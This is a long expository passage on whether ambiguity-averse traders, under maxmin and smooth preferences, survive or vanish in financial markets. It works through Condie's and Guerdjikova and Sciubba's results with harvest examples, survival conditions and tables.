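One of the probabilities in a maxmin trader's set gives his chosen plan its lowest expected utility. An expected-utility trader who held that probability would choose the same plan at the same prices, so the probability is called the maxmin trader's effective belief. Blume and Easley's condition for an efficient allocation holds for him when his effective belief replaces an actual one, so the results they derived from it still apply. His wealth therefore depends on how well his effective belief predicts the states.

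If the trader is equally well off in every state, all the probabilities in his set give his plan the same value, so no single one makes it look worst. His effective belief is then whichever member of the set is consistent with market prices.

Luca Rigotti, Chris Shannon and Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2008 how to derive effective beliefs for all known models of ambiguity aversion, according to Guerdjikova and Sciubba. Ambiguity aversion can also change the effective discount factor under the smooth rule, but not under the maxmin rule.

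An effective belief describes a trader's choice in one situation and may not predict his choice in another. *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity* (2014) makes this point about an investor who divides his money between a safe asset and a risky one. The worst case is often that the risky asset returns no more than the safe one, and an expected-utility investor who believed this would buy none of the risky asset. But if the risky asset became cheaper, his belief would stay the same, while the ambiguity-averse investor's effective belief could change.

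### Why the maxmin trader vanishes

Souza da Silva supposes that the trader survives and derives a contradiction. Survival requires that any event with a positive true probability also have a positive probability under the trader's effective belief, including events that concern the whole future. For example, if a state occurs half the time, a trader who always acts on a probability of 0.4 assigns zero probability to the long-run frequency that will be observed, so he cannot survive. When the requirement holds, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that his forecasts for the next period converge to the truth.

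Suppose the trader keeps returning to positions in which he is better off in some states than in others. The expected value of such a position falls as probability moves from the better states to the worse ones, so its minimum lies at the edge of his set. The truth lies at least a fixed distance inside that edge. His effective belief is therefore wrong by at least that distance each time he returns to such a position, and his forecasts cannot converge to the truth.

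The alternative is that he is fully insured from some date on, consuming the same amount in every state. If his forecasts also converge to the truth, efficiency requires the other survivors' consumption to become nearly equal across states too. Total consumption would then hardly vary across states, which contradicts the assumption of lasting aggregate risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a good harvest yields 1.2 units of grain and a bad one yields 1, each with a true probability of 0.5. A maxmin trader considers every probability of a good harvest from 0.4 to 0.6 and never narrows this range. His rival maximizes expected utility and knows the true probability. Both have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor.

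Suppose first that the maxmin trader owns nearly all the wealth. He eats most of the harvest whatever its size, so a good harvest leaves him better off and he acts as if it has probability 0.4. The log of his consumption relative to his rival's falls by log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223, after a good harvest and rises by log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, after a bad one. On average, it falls by about 0.020 per period. At that rate, the ratio would fall by a factor of 100 in about 225 periods.

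While he is this rich, he also influences prices. With the two securities' prices scaled to sum to one, the security that pays one unit after a good harvest costs about 0.357. It would cost 0.455 if his rival owned everything. An outside observer would take the maxmin trader for an expected-utility trader who thinks good harvests are rarer than they are. *Living with ambiguity* states the general result that when ambiguity-averse investors influence prices, the data cannot distinguish them from pessimistic expected-utility investors.

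As he grows poorer, his rival can take over all the risk. Guerdjikova and Sciubba summarize Condie's result by saying that a maxmin trader vanishes unless he is completely insured, which might suggest that insurance is enough to save him. Souza da Silva works through a similar economy, in which the set runs from 1/3 to 2/3, and finds that it is not enough. Suppose the maxmin trader consumes x after either harvest. His rival then consumes 1 − x after a bad harvest and 1.2 − x after a good one, and by the efficiency condition the maxmin trader's effective odds of a bad harvest are

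(1.2 − x)/(1 − x).

The true odds are one to one, but this ratio is always greater than 1.2. Even when x is close to zero, the effective probability of a good harvest is only about 0.455, and the trader loses about 0.004 per period.

The insured maxmin trader's wealth shrinks because he pays for insurance. Grain is less scarce after a good harvest, so the security that pays then costs only 0.455, although it pays half the time. His rival earns this premium by bearing the risk. The maxmin trader turns it down because, under his worst-case belief, the security pays only 40 percent of the time.

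Souza da Silva calculates the worst probability from next period's consumption alone. Under the recursive rule above, the trader considers the value of his whole future, which makes his loss much smaller. A patient trader can spread the effect of one bad harvest over many periods, so a little extra wealth after a bad harvest leaves him equally well off either way. If he is already poor, his effective odds of a bad harvest are 1.2 raised to the power 1 − β. The table compares the two calculations for such a trader.

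| What the trader considers | Effective probability of a good harvest | Loss per period | Periods to fall by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next period only | 0.455 | 0.0041 | 1,100 |
| Whole future, β = 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.0010 | 4,400 |
| Whole future, β = 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.00004 | 111,000 |
| Whole future, β = 0.96 | 0.498 | 0.000007 | 690,000 |

He still vanishes in every row, but with one harvest a year and a discount factor of 0.96, he does so too slowly for anyone to notice. The loss would be larger if bad harvests came in long runs, because savings would then cover less of the shortfall. Still, the theorem is about a limit, which can be too far off to matter for a patient trader who has already insured himself.

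The conclusion also depends on the traders being equally patient. If the maxmin trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and his rival has one of 0.96, his greater patience adds about 0.010 per period to the log of his relative consumption. This is less than the 0.020 he loses while he is rich and exposed to the harvest, but more than he loses while he is poor and insured. His share of wealth therefore tends to rise when it is small and fall when it is large. Neither trader vanishes, and the maxmin trader's caution continues to affect prices.

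### When he survives, and why prices do not change

Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, interprets Condie's result as saying that a maxmin trader survives against an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs only if the true distribution lies in the interior of the maxmin trader's set and he is completely insured. The second requirement must also rule out lasting aggregate risk, because the trader in the example is insured and still vanishes. The first is slightly too strong, because a trader can also survive when the true distribution lies on the boundary of his set. With two states, equal discount factors and a set that never changes, the outcomes are as follows.

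| Position of the truth | No aggregate risk | Lasting aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly inside the set | Survives, fully insured | Vanishes |
| On the edge of the set | Survives, fully insured | Survives if the truth is his worst case |
| Outside the set | Vanishes | Vanishes |

When the truth lies at the edge of a trader's set of probabilities, he survives only if that edge is his worst case. Suppose the true probability of a good harvest is 0.5. If his set runs from 0.5 to 0.6, his worst case is correct, so he accepts his share of the harvest risk and does as well as his rival. With a set from 0.4 to 0.5, he would act on 0.4 and vanish.

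A surviving maxmin trader has no effect of his own on prices. If every harvest yields the same amount and the true probabilities are in his set, both traders consume a constant amount. The prices of the two Arrow securities then equal the true probabilities, however the traders divide the wealth. Replacing the maxmin trader with an expected-utility trader who knew the odds would not change these prices. The same is true in the edge case, where his effective belief equals the true probabilities. Beker concludes that maxmin traders never affect prices in the long run.

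That conclusion applies once the traders who will vanish have done so. Before then, ambiguity-averse investors can have visible effects even if their aversion is milder. Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon (2018), in *Trading ambiguity*, study investors who follow a version of the smooth rule and differ in how much they dislike ambiguity, in a market where some assets are more ambiguous than others. The investors' portfolios, asset prices and trading after public news all depart from standard theory.

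Condie's theorem also assumes that everyone has the same information. If an ambiguity-averse trader knows something that others do not and stays out of the market, the price may never reflect that information. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's video *Modeling Asset Markets when Knowledge is Ambiguous* presents Condie's work on this problem. His example is a coin for which investors know only that heads and tails each have at least a 25 percent chance. When investors act on such ambiguous knowledge, asset prices do not reflect all the private information in the market.

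### Staying out of the market

James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed in 1992 that an investor who dislikes ambiguity can have a range of prices at which he neither buys an asset nor sells it short, like the maxmin trader offered a security on the black ball. A trader whose set of probabilities for the good state runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and whose income does not depend on the state, will neither buy nor short a security on the good state at prices between 0.4 and 0.6.

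Anthropelos and Schneider (2022), in *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity*, find something similar for investors who weigh the worst case together with the best one. The amount such an investor wants to hold has kinks that resemble the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices. If all investors' prior beliefs are identical or close enough, the best outcome is no trade. Market selection works only through trade, so it would stop in such a market. Anthropelos and Schneider also find that differences in attitudes to ambiguity can be enough to make trade worthwhile again.

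How much wealth a trader loses by abstaining depends on why the price differs from the true probability. Suppose there is no aggregate risk, the true probability is 0.5, and a mistaken trader has pushed the price down to 0.45. The abstainer's effective belief is then 0.45, and he falls behind an accurate trader with logarithmic utility by about 0.005 per period. But the mistaken trader also loses wealth, and as he vanishes, the price returns to 0.5 and the abstainer's loss stops growing. The abstainer survives with a smaller share of wealth. If the price is low because of aggregate risk, it stays low, and so does his effective belief.

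### Limit orders

Whether the range of prices without trade is a sign of ambiguity aversion depends on how people trade. Dow and Werlang's investor sees the price and then decides whether to trade. In many markets, investors can instead place limit orders, which buy or sell only if the price reaches a stated level. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) prove in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* that when traders can do this, an expected-utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk could behave exactly as any ambiguity-averse investor does.

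The trader with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 helps show why. Before the price is known, he places orders to buy below 0.4 and sell above 0.6, with none in between. An expected-utility trader who also orders before seeing the price may believe that the price will be informative. He might think the good state has a 0.45 chance if the price is 0.45 and a 0.55 chance if the price is 0.55. He then has no reason to trade at either price, and would leave the same gap in his orders. Because his single belief covers prices and states together, it can match behavior that no fixed probability of the good state could explain.

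Greinecker and Kuzmics conclude that, with limit orders available, ambiguity aversion adds nothing to the explanation of how people invest. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer ambiguity aversion from trading records. But Condie's theorem still applies to the maxmin trader, because the belief that matches his orders can be false. In an economy without aggregate risk where accurate traders hold the wealth, the price of a security equals its probability of paying, so a trader who treats the price as the probability loses nothing. In the harvest economy, the good-harvest security costs 0.455 but pays half the time, so a trader who treats its price as the probability is wrong and loses wealth, whatever his reasons.

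### Is it ignorance or caution?

Guerdjikova and Sciubba object that maxmin traders may vanish because of poorer information rather than caution. Giving the maxmin trader a different rival tests this objection. Suppose the chance of a good harvest is still 0.5, but the expected-utility trader is just as ignorant as the maxmin trader and has settled on 0.7. His error makes him lose about 0.087 per period. The maxmin trader's effective belief stays between 0.4 and 0.6, so he loses at most about 0.020 per period on average, and the expected-utility trader vanishes. The same happens to any rival with a fixed belief outside that range. Condie's theorem therefore does not establish that committing to one probability is better than keeping a set, since a trader who commits to a bad guess can do far worse.

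Caution can still cost a trader wealth, despite the objection. The maxmin trader acts as if something false were true, even though his set of probabilities contains the truth. Guerdjikova and Sciubba themselves find that some smooth ambiguity-averse traders vanish in expectation under aggregate risk, even with correct beliefs and the same information as everyone else. The objection does defeat the stronger reading of the theorem, that maxmin traders lose to expected-utility traders in general. They are sure to lose only if someone in the market knows the odds or learns them.

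### Is the maxmin rule too extreme?

Their other objection is that the maxmin rule allows only an extreme attitude to ambiguity. Using a smaller set of probabilities does not help, because a trader who considers only those from 0.49 to 0.51 still satisfies the conditions of the theorem and so vanishes too. While he is exposed to the harvest, he loses about 0.0002 per period, or a factor of 100 in about 23,000 periods.

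Souza da Silva looks instead at how the trader treats the probabilities in his set. A maxmin trader takes all of them equally seriously and ignores any outside it. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced a more general rule in 2006, under which the trader assigns each probability a penalty before he looks for the worst case. An implausible probability has a large penalty, so it determines his choice only if it makes his plan look very bad.

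In Souza da Silva's example, the true probability is 0.5, and the penalty on any other probability is a number ε times its distance from 0.5. If total output is 1 in the bad state and 1 + δ in the good one, the trader acts on the true probability whenever

ε > log(1 + δ).

The right side is the difference in his utility between a good state and a bad one when he bears his proportional share of the risk. If the penalty rises faster than this difference, a more pessimistic probability never becomes his worst case. For harvests of 1 and 1.2, ε must exceed about 0.18. Such a trader survives alongside an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs, even though there is aggregate risk and he would refuse larger gambles that an expected-utility trader would accept. Souza da Silva also proves that a less ambiguity-averse trader survives whenever a more averse one does, if their penalties on the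 relevant belief are equal.

The example shows that Condie's conclusion does not extend to every kind of ambiguity aversion. But the surviving trader is a special case, because his penalty is zero only at the true probability, which means he already considers the truth most plausible. If his penalty were zero at 0.55 instead and just as steep, he would act on 0.55 and vanish like any other trader with that belief. When he survives, he acts exactly as an expected-utility trader with correct beliefs would, so prices are the same as if he were not ambiguity-averse.

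## The view that ambiguity-averse traders can survive and take over

*Survival with Ambiguity* describes ambiguity-averse traders who survive and affect prices, whereas the survivors in Condie's economy and in Souza da Silva's example have no effect of their own on prices. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2015, Guerdjikova and Sciubba prove that some smooth ambiguity-averse traders drive expected-utility traders out of the market, although both types know the true odds and have the same discount factor. The ambiguity-averse traders lose wealth by acting on distorted probabilities, but their aversion also makes them save more, and the extra saving can outweigh the loss.

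### An economy in which everyone is right

The economy has bounded resources, and its traders can bet on the states but not on the distribution that governs them. Some traders maximize expected utility and others follow the recursive smooth rule. All have correct beliefs and the same patience, so any difference in survival must come from φ.

Suppose there are two equally likely climate patterns, which farmers can't observe. The chance of a good harvest is 0.2 under one and 0.8 under the other. If the same pattern prevails forever, farmers can eventually infer it from the harvests. Guerdjikova and Sciubba call this vanishing ambiguity. If the pattern changes at random every year, farmers can't use past harvests to infer the current one, and the ambiguity is persistent. The published version also lets the odds depend on the current state, so that a bad year can make another bad year more likely.

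Under persistent ambiguity, a trader with correct beliefs knows both patterns and how often each occurs. An expected-utility trader averages them and treats the harvest as a fair coin toss. The smooth trader, with the same knowledge, still dislikes the difference between the patterns.

Two technical assumptions matter later. The first is that every model gives each possible state at least a fixed minimum probability, so traders can never be certain of the pattern from a single harvest. The second is that the utility of consuming nothing is zero, which keeps the value of every plan positive and allows φ to be a logarithm. That assumption rules out logarithmic utility of consumption, because the log of zero is minus infinity.

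### How aversion changes beliefs and saving

An expected-utility trader buys an Arrow security until its price q(s) equals what the extra consumption is worth to him:

q(s) = β p(s) u′(c(s)) / u′(c).

Here p(s) is the probability of state s averaged over the models, c is his consumption today, and c(s) is his consumption next period if s occurs. The smooth trader's condition has the same form, except that π̂(s) replaces p(s) and βD replaces β:

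q(s) = β D π̂(s) u′(c(s)) / u′(c).

To calculate these terms, let yₙ be the expected value of his position next period under model n. Let m be the certain value that he considers as good as the ambiguous plan, so that φ(m) = Σₙ μₙ φ(yₙ). Then

π̂(s) = Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ) πₙ(s) / Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ),

D = Σₙ μₙ φ′(yₙ) / φ′(m).

The probabilities π̂(s) are his effective beliefs. Because φ is concave, its slope φ′ is larger at low values, so he gives extra weight to the models under which his plan does badly. His effective beliefs equal the truth if his plan has the same value under every model. Otherwise they are generally wrong, and he loses wealth at a rate equal to their relative entropy, as would an expected-utility trader who held those beliefs.

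The product βD is his effective discount factor. D measures how much m rises when the plan's value rises by one small unit under every model. An expected-utility trader's D is always one. A smooth trader's D can exceed one, because becoming richer may also make him mind the ambiguity less. Suppose his plan is worth 1 under one model and 2 under another, the models are equally likely, and φ is the logarithm. He then considers the plan as good as a sure value of √2, or about 1.414. If saving adds 0.1 to both values, m rises by about 0.106. The extra 0.006 comes from his minding the ambiguity less, and it gives him a reason to save that an expected-utility trader does not have.

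Whether this happens depends on his absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′. If this aversion falls as the value of his plan rises, D is greater than one whenever the plan is ambiguous. D equals one if the aversion is constant and is less than one if it increases. A trader with increasing aversion minds the same difference between models more when he is richer, so he saves less.

Over time, the ratio of the smooth trader's marginal utility to his rival's shows who is gaining. In each period, the expected change in the log of this ratio is

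Σₛ p(s) log [ p(s)/π̂(s) ] − log D.

The sum is the loss from his effective beliefs, and log D is the gain from his extra saving. On average, he gains on his rival when log D exceeds the sum. An expected-utility trader with fixed beliefs has a fixed survival index, but the smooth trader's two terms change with his wealth and his plan.

### When ambiguity aversion makes no lasting difference

If ambiguity vanishes, a smooth trader survives almost surely, provided that he initially gives the true model some weight and that a technical condition holds, which limits how much a small revision of his weights can change his choices. The usual forms of φ satisfy this condition, and the strength of his aversion does not otherwise matter.

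Suppose the chance of a good harvest is 0.8 forever, and a trader starts with equal weights on 0.2 and 0.8. After ten harvests, eight of them good, the odds in favor of the true model are 4,096 to 1. A very ambiguity-averse trader might act as if the worse model were 32 times as likely as he thinks, but this still leaves effective odds of 128 to 1. After twenty harvests, sixteen of them good, the effective odds exceed 500,000 to 1. His errors shrink so fast that his total loss stays finite. For the same reason, his aversion has no effect on prices in the long run.

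Without aggregate risk, smooth traders survive even if ambiguity persists. Each trader can then consume the same amount in every state, so each trader's plan has the same value under every model. In the example with changing patterns, the security that pays after a good harvest costs half as much as a security that pays in both states, just as it would if everyone maximized expected utility.

### Persistent ambiguity with aggregate risk

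If total output varies, someone has to bear the difference between good and bad harvests. Under persistent ambiguity, the smooth trader usually bears some of it, because a small position in the harvest earns the premium for bearing risk and barely changes how his prospects differ between models. He therefore acts on beliefs that are somewhat wrong, and his survival depends on D.

The outcome turns on his ambiguity prudence, −φ‴/φ″, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the models makes him want to save. Beker states the published condition for dominance as

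−φ‴/φ″ ≥ 2 × (−φ″/φ′),

so ambiguity prudence has to be at least twice ambiguity aversion. A trader who meets this condition survives almost surely, and his expected-utility rival vanishes almost surely. The table gives the outcomes for different kinds of φ.

| Absolute ambiguity aversion | Example of φ | Effective discount factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 10y − y², for y below 5 | Below β | Vanishes |
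| Constant | −e^(−αy) | Equal to β | Vanishes |
| Decreasing, prudence at least twice aversion | log y or √y | Above β | Drives out his rival |
| Decreasing, prudence less than twice aversion | −1/y | Above β | Not settled by the theorem |

A trader with constant absolute aversion cares about the absolute difference in value between models. This difference shrinks as he gets poorer, so his effective beliefs approach the truth and his losses slow, but nothing offsets those losses. A trader with constant relative aversion cares about the proportional difference, which need not shrink with his wealth. Guerdjikova and Sciubba find that this second trader's extra saving is especially strong when he is close to ruin, which keeps his consumption from converging to zero.

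The 2012 working paper made a weaker claim. It showed that traders whose φ is a logarithm or a power function with an exponent between zero and one survive with positive probability and "in expectations." Surviving in expectations means that the long-run average of the log ratio of marginal utilities has a nonpositive expected value. Neither result rules out paths on which the ambiguity-averse trader vanishes, and the working paper did not claim that his rival vanishes. For traders with constant or increasing aversion, it concluded only that they vanish with positive probability and in expectation.

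Under the condition on prudence, the smooth trader survives almost surely. The trader would vanish only if the log ratio rose to infinity. The expected change in the log ratio is never positive, whatever has happened so far. It can still rise after an unlucky harvest, but the size of each change has a fixed bound. A quantity with both properties has zero probability of rising to infinity.

The published theorem requires the ambiguity to be "large" as well as persistent, so that traders cannot insure against it. Suppose, using Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, that total output depended only on whether a red ball appeared. The economy would have aggregate risk, but everyone would know the odds. A smooth trader could take his share of this risk without exposure to ambiguity. He would act on the true probabilities and survive, even with constant or increasing aversion. His aversion affects his survival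 only if the aggregate risk is itself ambiguous.

### A worked example

The earlier plan is worth 1 if the chance of a good harvest is 0.2 and 2 if it is 0.8, and the two models are equally likely. The trader's position next period is therefore worth about 2.33 after a good harvest and 0.67 after a bad one. The example holds these values fixed to compare the two effects. It is not an equilibrium, because traders with different attitudes would choose different plans.

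If a trader's φ is the logarithm, φ′ is 1 under the worse model and ½ under the better one. He therefore acts as if the worse model had a probability of two thirds, which gives a good harvest an effective probability of 0.4. The true probability is 0.5, so he loses 0.020 per period because of his beliefs. The average of φ′ is 0.75, while φ′(m) is 1/√2, or 0.707. D is therefore 1.061, and he gains its log, 0.059, per period. His net gain relative to an expected-utility trader who knows the same odds is about 0.038 per period.

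| φ | Certain value m | Effective chance of a good harvest | Gain from saving | Loss from beliefs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log y | 1.414 | 0.400 | 0.059 | 0.020 | +0.038 |
| −1/y | 1.333 | 0.320 | 0.105 | 0.069 | +0.036 |
| −1/y⁴ | 1.171 | 0.218 | 0.128 | 0.191 | −0.063 |
| −e^(−y) | 1.380 | 0.361 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| 10y − y² | 1.464 | 0.457 | −0.010 | 0.004 | −0.014 |

In the first three rows, the trader has constant relative ambiguity aversion, with coefficients of 1, 2 and 5. As the coefficient rises, he saves more, but his beliefs also become more distorted. At 5, he acts almost as if the worse model were certain, and he loses more from this than he gains from saving. The two effects balance at a coefficient of about 3.2.

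The strength of a trader's aversion therefore does not determine the outcome by itself. The quadratic trader in the last row demands the least compensation for ambiguity, valuing the plan at 1.464 when its average value is 1.5, yet he loses. The trader with a coefficient of 2 gains even though he is more averse than the exponential trader at these values.

### Why prudence must be twice aversion

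When a plan's value differs only slightly between models, the two effects are approximately

gain from saving = ½ v × aversion × (prudence − aversion),

loss from beliefs = ½ v × κ × aversion².

Here v is the variance of the plan's value across models, and κ is the share of that variance explained by next period's state. In the example, an observer who sees a good harvest puts the chance of the better model at 0.8, which raises the plan's expected value from 1.5 to 1.8. A bad harvest lowers it to 1.2. These changes account for 36 percent of the variance, so κ is 0.36.

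The trader gains if his prudence exceeds his aversion multiplied by 1 + κ. Since κ is at most one, prudence of twice his aversion is always enough, even when the models differ greatly. This doubled condition covers the worst case, in which each state reveals exactly which model produced it.

Beker interprets the doubled condition as equivalent to a "precautionary premium" at least as large as the ambiguity premium, the amount by which m falls short of the plan's average value. Under his definition of the precautionary premium, however, this comparison requires only that prudence be at least equal to aversion. That makes D at least one, so the trader saves at least as much as he would without ambiguity aversion, but the extra saving may not cover his losses. Replacing φ′ with its log in the definition gives the doubled condition.

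For constant relative ambiguity aversion with coefficient ρ, aversion at value y is ρ/y and prudence is (ρ + 1)/y. The condition becomes

ρ + 1 ≥ 2ρ,

so ρ cannot exceed 1. The logarithm is the borderline case. It still produces a gain in the example because the harvest only partly reveals the model. A trader with a coefficient of 2 fails the condition and gains anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an economy where the states revealed more about the models, he would lose.

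The limit of 1 also applies outside this family. If a trader meets the condition at every positive value, the reciprocal of his absolute aversion must rise by at least one for each unit of value. The reciprocal cannot be negative near zero, so at value y it is at least y. His absolute aversion there is therefore at most 1/y, and his relative aversion is at most 1. So the dominance theorem covers only fairly mild ambiguity aversion. In the example, any trader who meets the condition values the plan at 1.414 or more, so he would give up at most about 6 percent of its average value to remove the ambiguity.

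### How large the advantage is

The plan in the example doubles in value from one model to another, a very large difference for one period. With persistent ambiguity, this year's pattern affects only this year's harvest, while a patient trader's plan gets its value from many years of consumption.

In a more realistic economy, good harvests yield 1.2 units and bad ones yield 1. The chance of a good harvest is again 0.2 or 0.8, drawn anew each year. Let φ be the logarithm, let the utility of consumption be 2√c, and suppose the ambiguity-averse trader already owns nearly everything. With a discount factor of 0.96, his plan is worth only about 0.2 percent more under the better model than under the worse one. He gains about 0.0000004 per year, so his rival's consumption takes about six million years to fall by a factor of 100. The effect is larger when traders are less patient, because they care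 more about the next harvest. The same fall takes about 960,000 years with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 39,000 years with 0.5.

The advantage is so small that the result is fragile. If the rival's discount factor were 0.9600004 instead of 0.96, he would stop losing ground. Any higher discount factor would protect him from ruin, and real people surely differ in patience by more than this. The advantage would be greater if bad harvests came in long runs, which the published version allows, because one year's state would then affect the value of many later years.

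Guerdjikova and Sciubba use the same calculation in the working paper to argue that the equity premium is higher on paths where ambiguity-averse traders survive, because those traders save more than expected-utility traders do. Standard models predict a much smaller premium than the one observed, which is known as the equity premium puzzle. Guerdjikova and Sciubba conclude that the puzzle can persist if ambiguity does not vanish and some investors have constant relative ambiguity aversion. The dominance result answers the objection that such investors would lose their wealth and stop affecting the premium, but it doesn't establish that their effect is large.

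In the economy with a discount factor of 0.96, a claim to the next harvest earns on average 0.416 percent more than a safe claim if an expected-utility trader owns everything, and 0.422 percent more if the ambiguity-averse trader does. In this calculation the increase comes from his pessimistic effective beliefs and not from his extra saving, which raises the prices of both claims in the same proportion. Stronger aversion would raise the premium further, but the condition for dominance caps the aversion coefficient at 1. Explaining a larger premium with these traders would therefore require longer-lasting differences between good and bad times.

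### Thrift and judgment

The main objection to reading this as a success for caution is that the ambiguity-averse trader takes over because he saves more, even though his effective beliefs are worse than his rival's. For the same reason, a patient trader with mistaken beliefs can defeat an impatient one with accurate beliefs in Blume and Easley's economy. The two traders are assumed to have equal discount factors, but the ambiguity-averse trader saves as though his were higher.

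Thrift can even compensate for mistakes in the trader's actual beliefs. Suppose the logarithmic trader in the worked example wrongly gives the worse model a weight of 0.6. His average belief about a good harvest is then 0.44, and his aversion lowers his effective belief to 0.35. He loses 0.047 per period through his beliefs but gains 0.054 through saving, so he still gains on a rival who knows the truth and acts on it. The working paper left open whether ambiguity-averse traders could survive with wrong beliefs. This calculation suggests that some could, although it too holds the value of the plan fixed.

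The result is therefore a counterexample to the market selection hypothesis. In the long run, prices reflect the ambiguity-averse trader's effective beliefs, even though his rival acts on the true probabilities. The rival is still acting optimally, because he prefers to consume more now and accept a shrinking share later.

Guerdjikova and Sciubba's interpretation can be defended on the grounds that the trader saves more because he is ambiguity-averse. If φ were a straight line, he would save exactly as much as his rival. A result that works through saving is therefore no less relevant to whether ambiguity aversion can persist in a market and keep affecting prices. But the result does not support the idea that ambiguity-averse traders prosper because they avoid bad bets. Jaroslav Borovička has found that saving also affects survival under another class of preferences, in which a trader does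 not value the future as a simple discounted sum.

### Other rules and lasting disagreement

Massari (2020) returned to the question of survival in *On the survival of ambiguity averse traders*, and others have examined different rules and markets. In *Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences*, Pietro da Silva (2015) extended the results of his thesis, in which a trader attaches a penalty to each probability before looking for the worst case. One addition concerns "multiplier" preferences, where the trader starts from a reference belief and penalizes any other belief in proportion to its relative entropy from that reference.

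If such a trader's utility from consuming nothing is finite, he survives if and only if his reference belief gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, including events that concern the whole future. A correct reference belief meets this requirement, so he can survive when there is aggregate risk and a rival who maximizes expected utility with accurate beliefs. Unlike the smooth trader who takes over, he does not need a higher effective discount factor.

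The trader survives because his caution fades. In da Silva's version of the rule, the penalty on the beliefs about each new period grows by a factor of 1/β per period, where β is the discount factor. When β is 0.96, the penalty doubles about every 17 periods, so the trader's effective belief moves closer and closer to his reference belief. If the penalty did not grow, he would act like the smooth trader with constant absolute aversion, with each state counted as a separate model, and would keep losing wealth under aggregate risk. The result is therefore closer to the case of vanishing ambiguity than to the dominance theorem.

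Araujo, da Silva and Faro (2016), in *Ambiguity aversion in the long run*, asked how far smooth traders can disagree if the market is to have an equilibrium. Traders in their economy may default on their promises but suffer a penalty if they do. The paper proves that an equilibrium can exist only if the traders' average beliefs, meaning the weighted average of each trader's models, converge over time. The traders' views about how much ambiguity there is and their attitudes to it need not converge.

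An earlier version of the proof, in Souza da Silva's thesis, shows what can go wrong when one trader's average belief makes an event almost impossible and another's gives it a substantial probability. The first trader can sell promises to pay if the event occurs, spend the proceeds at once and default if he has to. By his own beliefs, the expected penalty is negligible, so whatever his plan, he would do better by selling more. The thesis applies φ once, to lifetime utility. If the traders' average beliefs never differ by more than a constant factor, each trader's consumption stays above a fixed positive level, however ambiguity-averse he is.

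In an example from the thesis, one trader gives equal weight to two models, and another is certain that their average is correct. They make the same predictions, but only the first perceives ambiguity. With the changing climate pattern, the first trader would think that the chance of a good harvest switches at random between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second that it is always 0.5. Either way, harvests would behave like tosses of a fair coin, so no record of them, however long, could show which trader is right. The correct beliefs about ambiguity that Guerdjikova and Sciubba assume would therefore have to come from some other source.

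## The view that market structure decides who survives

In economies with bounded resources and a market for every observable state, Condie's maxmin traders vanish and the most prudent of Guerdjikova and Sciubba's smooth traders take over. If those conditions change, traders with accurate beliefs may lose their wealth to optimists, to pessimists or to people who save more. On this view, the beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity that survive depend on which bets traders can make, how fast the economy grows, and how traders' preferences connect risk with saving.

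### Missing markets

Blume and Easley construct an economy in which a trader with correct beliefs loses ground to an over-optimist. The only asset turns each unit invested into two units next period. One buyer knows this, while the other is certain each unit will become three. A third trader, who also knows the true return, sells them the asset. Both buyers have a discount factor of about 0.35 and a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, of one half.

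When γ is below one, people save more if they expect a higher return. In this example, the accurate buyer saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the over-optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the true return, so the over-optimist's wealth rises by half relative to the accurate buyer's every period. After n periods, the accurate buyer's share of their joint wealth is

1 / (1 + 1.5ⁿ),

which falls from one half to 1.7 percent in ten periods.

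The accurate buyer cannot profit from his knowledge because no security lets him bet against the over-optimist on the point they disagree about. If one did, the over-optimist would buy claims on the high return from him, and those claims would never pay. Blume and Easley note that with complete markets the over-optimist would vanish and both accurate traders would survive.

With these numbers, however, the over-optimist keeps only three quarters of his wealth from one period to the next and the accurate buyer keeps half, so both become negligible beside the third trader. Changing the discount factor to about 0.41 would repair this flaw. With the same returns, the over-optimist's wealth would then hold steady and the accurate buyer's would fall by a third each period.

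The example depends more on γ. If both buyers had logarithmic utility, they would save the same fraction of their wealth whatever return they expected, and their shares would never change. If γ were 2, the over-optimist would save 18 percent less than the accurate buyer, and a pessimist would gain instead. When markets are missing, inaccurate beliefs therefore don't necessarily reduce a trader's share, and no particular error is always an advantage.

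Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay (2010) studied a wider class of incomplete markets. Blume and Easley, who summarize an earlier draft, describe an economy in which the only assets are money and one risky asset. In one example, a patient trader with correct beliefs vanishes. Some trader commonly vanishes in these economies, and beliefs do not determine which one. Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2017), in *Do Markets Prove Pessimists Right?*, cite this work and a 2012 paper by Tarek Coury and Emanuela Sciubba for the conclusion that correct beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for survival in incomplete markets.

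Inaccurate beliefs need not threaten a trader's survival if he cannot trade on his errors. Suppose states A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a trader believes they are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. With complete markets and an accurate, equally patient rival, he would lose about 0.165 per period by betting on B against C. But if traders can bet only on whether A occurs, and his income is the same in B and C, his error never affects what he does. The same applies to a maxmin trader who knows the probability of A but knows nothing about how the remaining probability divides between B and C. Nothing he can buy or sell is ambiguous, so he behaves like an expected-utility trader who knows the odds.

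### Growing economies

When total resources grow without limit, the survival index needs another term. Suppose each trader has a constant γᵢ, and the log of total resources grows by g per period on average. Blume and Easley's amended index ranks traders in the same order as

k̂ᵢ = kᵢ − γᵢ g,

where kᵢ is the index for a bounded economy. The trader with the highest k̂ᵢ ends up with nearly all the consumption.

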